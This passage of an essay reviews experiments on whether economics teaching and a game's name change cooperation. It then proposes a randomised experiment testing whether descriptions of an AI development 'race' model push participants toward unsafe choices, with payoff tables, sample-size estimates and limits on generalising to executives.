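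The gap nearly vanished when players could make unenforceable promises to cooperate. In those games, 28.6 per cent of economics majors and 25.9 per cent of others defected, compared with 71.8 and 47.3 per cent when promises were not allowed.

People who choose economics may already be less cooperative. Frank and colleagues compared students in their first two years with those in their last two, using only games without promises. Defection fell from 53.7 to 40.2 per cent among other students but only from 73.7 to 70.0 per cent among economics majors. The gap grew from 20 to 30 points, which is consistent with an effect of training. But two-thirds of the final gap was already present in the first two years, and the earlier and later groups were different students, so those who stayed in economics may have differed from those who left.

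Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996), in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?*, replied that play in games is a poor guide to real conduct. They left addressed envelopes containing money in classrooms, and people were more likely to post the ones left in economics classes. *The rapid evolution of homo economicus* (Ifcher and Zarghamee, 2018) reviews later work on charitable giving, which also leaned towards self-selection. Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier found that economics students differed from the start and that training had no effect. Yoram Bauman and Elaina Rose found no training effect among economics majors, but found one among students in other majors who took economics courses. Haucap and Mueller found that male economics students became less trustworthy as their studies went on, but so did male law students, so the content of economics may not be the cause.

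Ifcher and Zarghamee avoided self-selection by assigning lessons at random. They had 276 students play several games, read a short lesson on a screen and play again. One lesson explained how economists work out the best strategy by assuming that everyone is self-interested. Another reported how people had played in experiments, and a control lesson described how researchers design games.

Defection in the prisoner's dilemma rose from 59 to 82 per cent after the self-interest lesson and from 63 to 74 per cent after the control lesson. This is a small convergence test with a proper comparison group. The self-interest model predicts 100 per cent defection, so the gap between behaviour and prediction shrank by 23 points in the first group and 11 in the second, which leaves about 12 points as the effect of the lesson. A before-and-after comparison alone would have put the effect at 23 points,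 nearly twice as large. The 12-point effect is just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055), but among students who answered all the comprehension questions about the game correctly, the effect is 16 points and significant.

The lesson had a clearer effect when students chose how to split $20 with someone who could reject the offer. Their average offers fell from $8.76 to $4.70, while the control group's fell from $8.37 to $7.76. The lesson had no significant effect in a game about contributing to a common pot. The lesson about how people actually play had almost no effect.

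This is good evidence that a few paragraphs of theory can move behaviour towards the theory, at least for a few minutes. But part of the effect may be obedience. The self-interest lesson was headed "How to play games such as those you just played", and students may have taken it as an instruction. Executives could read a race model's description of what a rational developer does in the same way.

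### Changing only the name

Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross showed in 2004 that a game's name alone can affect whether people cooperate. They had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma called either the Community Game or the Wall Street Game, with the same payoffs. Among American students, roughly two-thirds cooperated under the first name and one-third under the second. A second experiment, with Israeli pilots and their instructors, also found a large effect. In both experiments, the name had a much larger effect than people who knew the players had expected, and the players' reputations did not predict who would cooperate. According to Aaron's summary in *Wall Street Game Teaching Note* (2024), most players of the Wall Street version also ended with fewer points.

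The effect is not reliable enough to assume that "race" would work the same way. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) found the reverse in a game where players took turns, as they contributed more under the Wall Street name. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* found mixed effects. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* describes an older experiment that is closer to the subject of states and companies. People cooperated more when they thought a game represented international negotiations than when they thought it represented economic bargaining.

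Researchers disagree about whether a name changes what players want or what they expect others to do. In the 2020 experiment, the difference between the names disappeared once the researchers controlled for players' beliefs about each other. A race model would also work by changing these beliefs if two equilibria are possible. But Frank and colleagues found that expectations don't explain everything. When they asked students what they would do if they knew that their partner would cooperate, 58 per cent of those in an economics class said they would defect, compared with 34 per cent of students outside economics.

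### The experiment nobody has run

A direct test would give all participants the same payoffs and randomly assign each to read one of three short texts, describing a race model, a pacing model or something neutral. Each participant would then choose Safe or Unsafe once, against a rival who had read the same text. A single choice is best, because later choices would also reflect reactions to the rival's earlier ones.

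Two games that differ in one number would show whether the text works by changing expectations. The payoffs, in pounds, could be:

| Own choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 6 | 1 |
| Unsafe | 5 in the stag hunt, 8 in the prisoner's dilemma | 3 |

In the stag hunt, a participant who cares only about money should choose Unsafe if there is more than a one-third chance that the rival will. In the prisoner's dilemma, Unsafe pays £2 more whatever the rival does. Among such participants, a race text that only changes expectations should therefore increase Unsafe play in the stag hunt and have no effect in the prisoner's dilemma.

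The race text would explain why a player who expects a rival to choose Unsafe does better by choosing Unsafe too, and say that its model predicts both will choose Unsafe. The pacing text would explain why both players do better if both choose Safe, and say that its model predicts that they will. Neither text should recommend a choice or present its prediction as certain. The neutral text, of about the same length, could describe how researchers draw up payoff tables. The shared instructions should not mention races or supremacy.

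The main outcome would be the share of participants who choose Unsafe. The researchers should write down the predictions before they collect any data:

| Finding | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The race text raises Unsafe play in the stag hunt but hardly in the prisoner's dilemma | A Barnesian effect through expectations |
| It raises Unsafe play about equally in both | A Barnesian effect, probably through obedience or a change in what people want |
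| It lowers Unsafe play | A counterperformative effect, with readers taking the model as a warning |
| The pacing text lowers Unsafe play in the stag hunt | A Barnesian effect of the pacing model |

After choosing, participants could earn a small bonus for guessing how likely their rival was to choose Unsafe. If the race text changed participants' choices but not their guesses, their expectations about the rival would be a poor explanation for the change.

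For a comparison of two groups at a 5 per cent significance level, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

participants, where p and q are the shares choosing Unsafe. Ifcher and Zarghamee's 12 points make 10 points a sensible target. Detecting a rise from 50 to 60 per cent takes 385 people per group. Showing that the text has an effect in one game and none in the other takes about twice as many, because the comparison then involves four uncertain averages. Three texts and two games with 800 people each would mean 4,800 participants and around £20,000 in payments. A sample the size of Domingos and Han's, divided among three texts, would reliably detect only a difference of nearly 20 points.

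Each person should play only one of the games, because *Games as frames* (Ockenfels and Schier, 2019) found that playing one game can change behaviour in a later, unrelated one. A participant's first game could therefore act as a lesson. The researchers would also have to stop online participants from asking a language model what to do, or at least record when they did. A separate version could test whether the race model influences players through AI advice, by giving everyone an AI adviser and randomising whether its hidden instructions include the model.

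### Can online participants stand in for executives?

Low stakes are the most obvious objection, but perhaps not the strongest. In *Social Learning and Coordination in High-Stakes Games*, Oberholzer-Gee, Waldfogel and White (2003) studied a television show whose contestants faced a similar dilemma. Almost half cooperated, and the rate did not change as the stakes rose from $200 to more than $10,000. This is some reassurance about a prize of £2, but much less about decisions worth billions or a catastrophe that would also harm people outside the race. In Domingos and Han's game, a setback hurts only the winner.

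Executives and officials have also heard race arguments for years, so one more page might affect them little, even if it strongly affected someone new to the subject. Ifcher and Zarghamee's results are some evidence against this, because their lesson affected students who had already studied economics or game theory at least as much as the rest. But those students had taken only a course or two, whereas a laboratory's leaders may have built their strategy around the argument.

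Leaders of companies and governments can also talk to each other, while most experimental participants can't. This could matter more than the difference in stakes. In the games that Frank and colleagues ran, unenforceable promises almost eliminated the gap between economics majors and others, so an experiment without communication may overstate the effect of a race model on rivals who can negotiate. Such an experiment may also understate the effect, because executives decide with colleagues, investors and boards, many of whom may have absorbed the same model and would question anyone who proposed to slow down.

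Experiments with online participants can show whether a race model can change choices when payoffs stay the same, and through which mechanism. They are a poor guide to how large the effect would be at a particular company. A smaller version with officials and AI developers' staff would help, as Hill and Stein's survey of structural biologists did for scientific races, although participants would face no consequences for their hypothetical decisions. A ministry that already planned to brief its teams on AI competition could go further by briefing them in random order. For a few weeks, all the teams would be making real decisions, but only some would have heard the race model.
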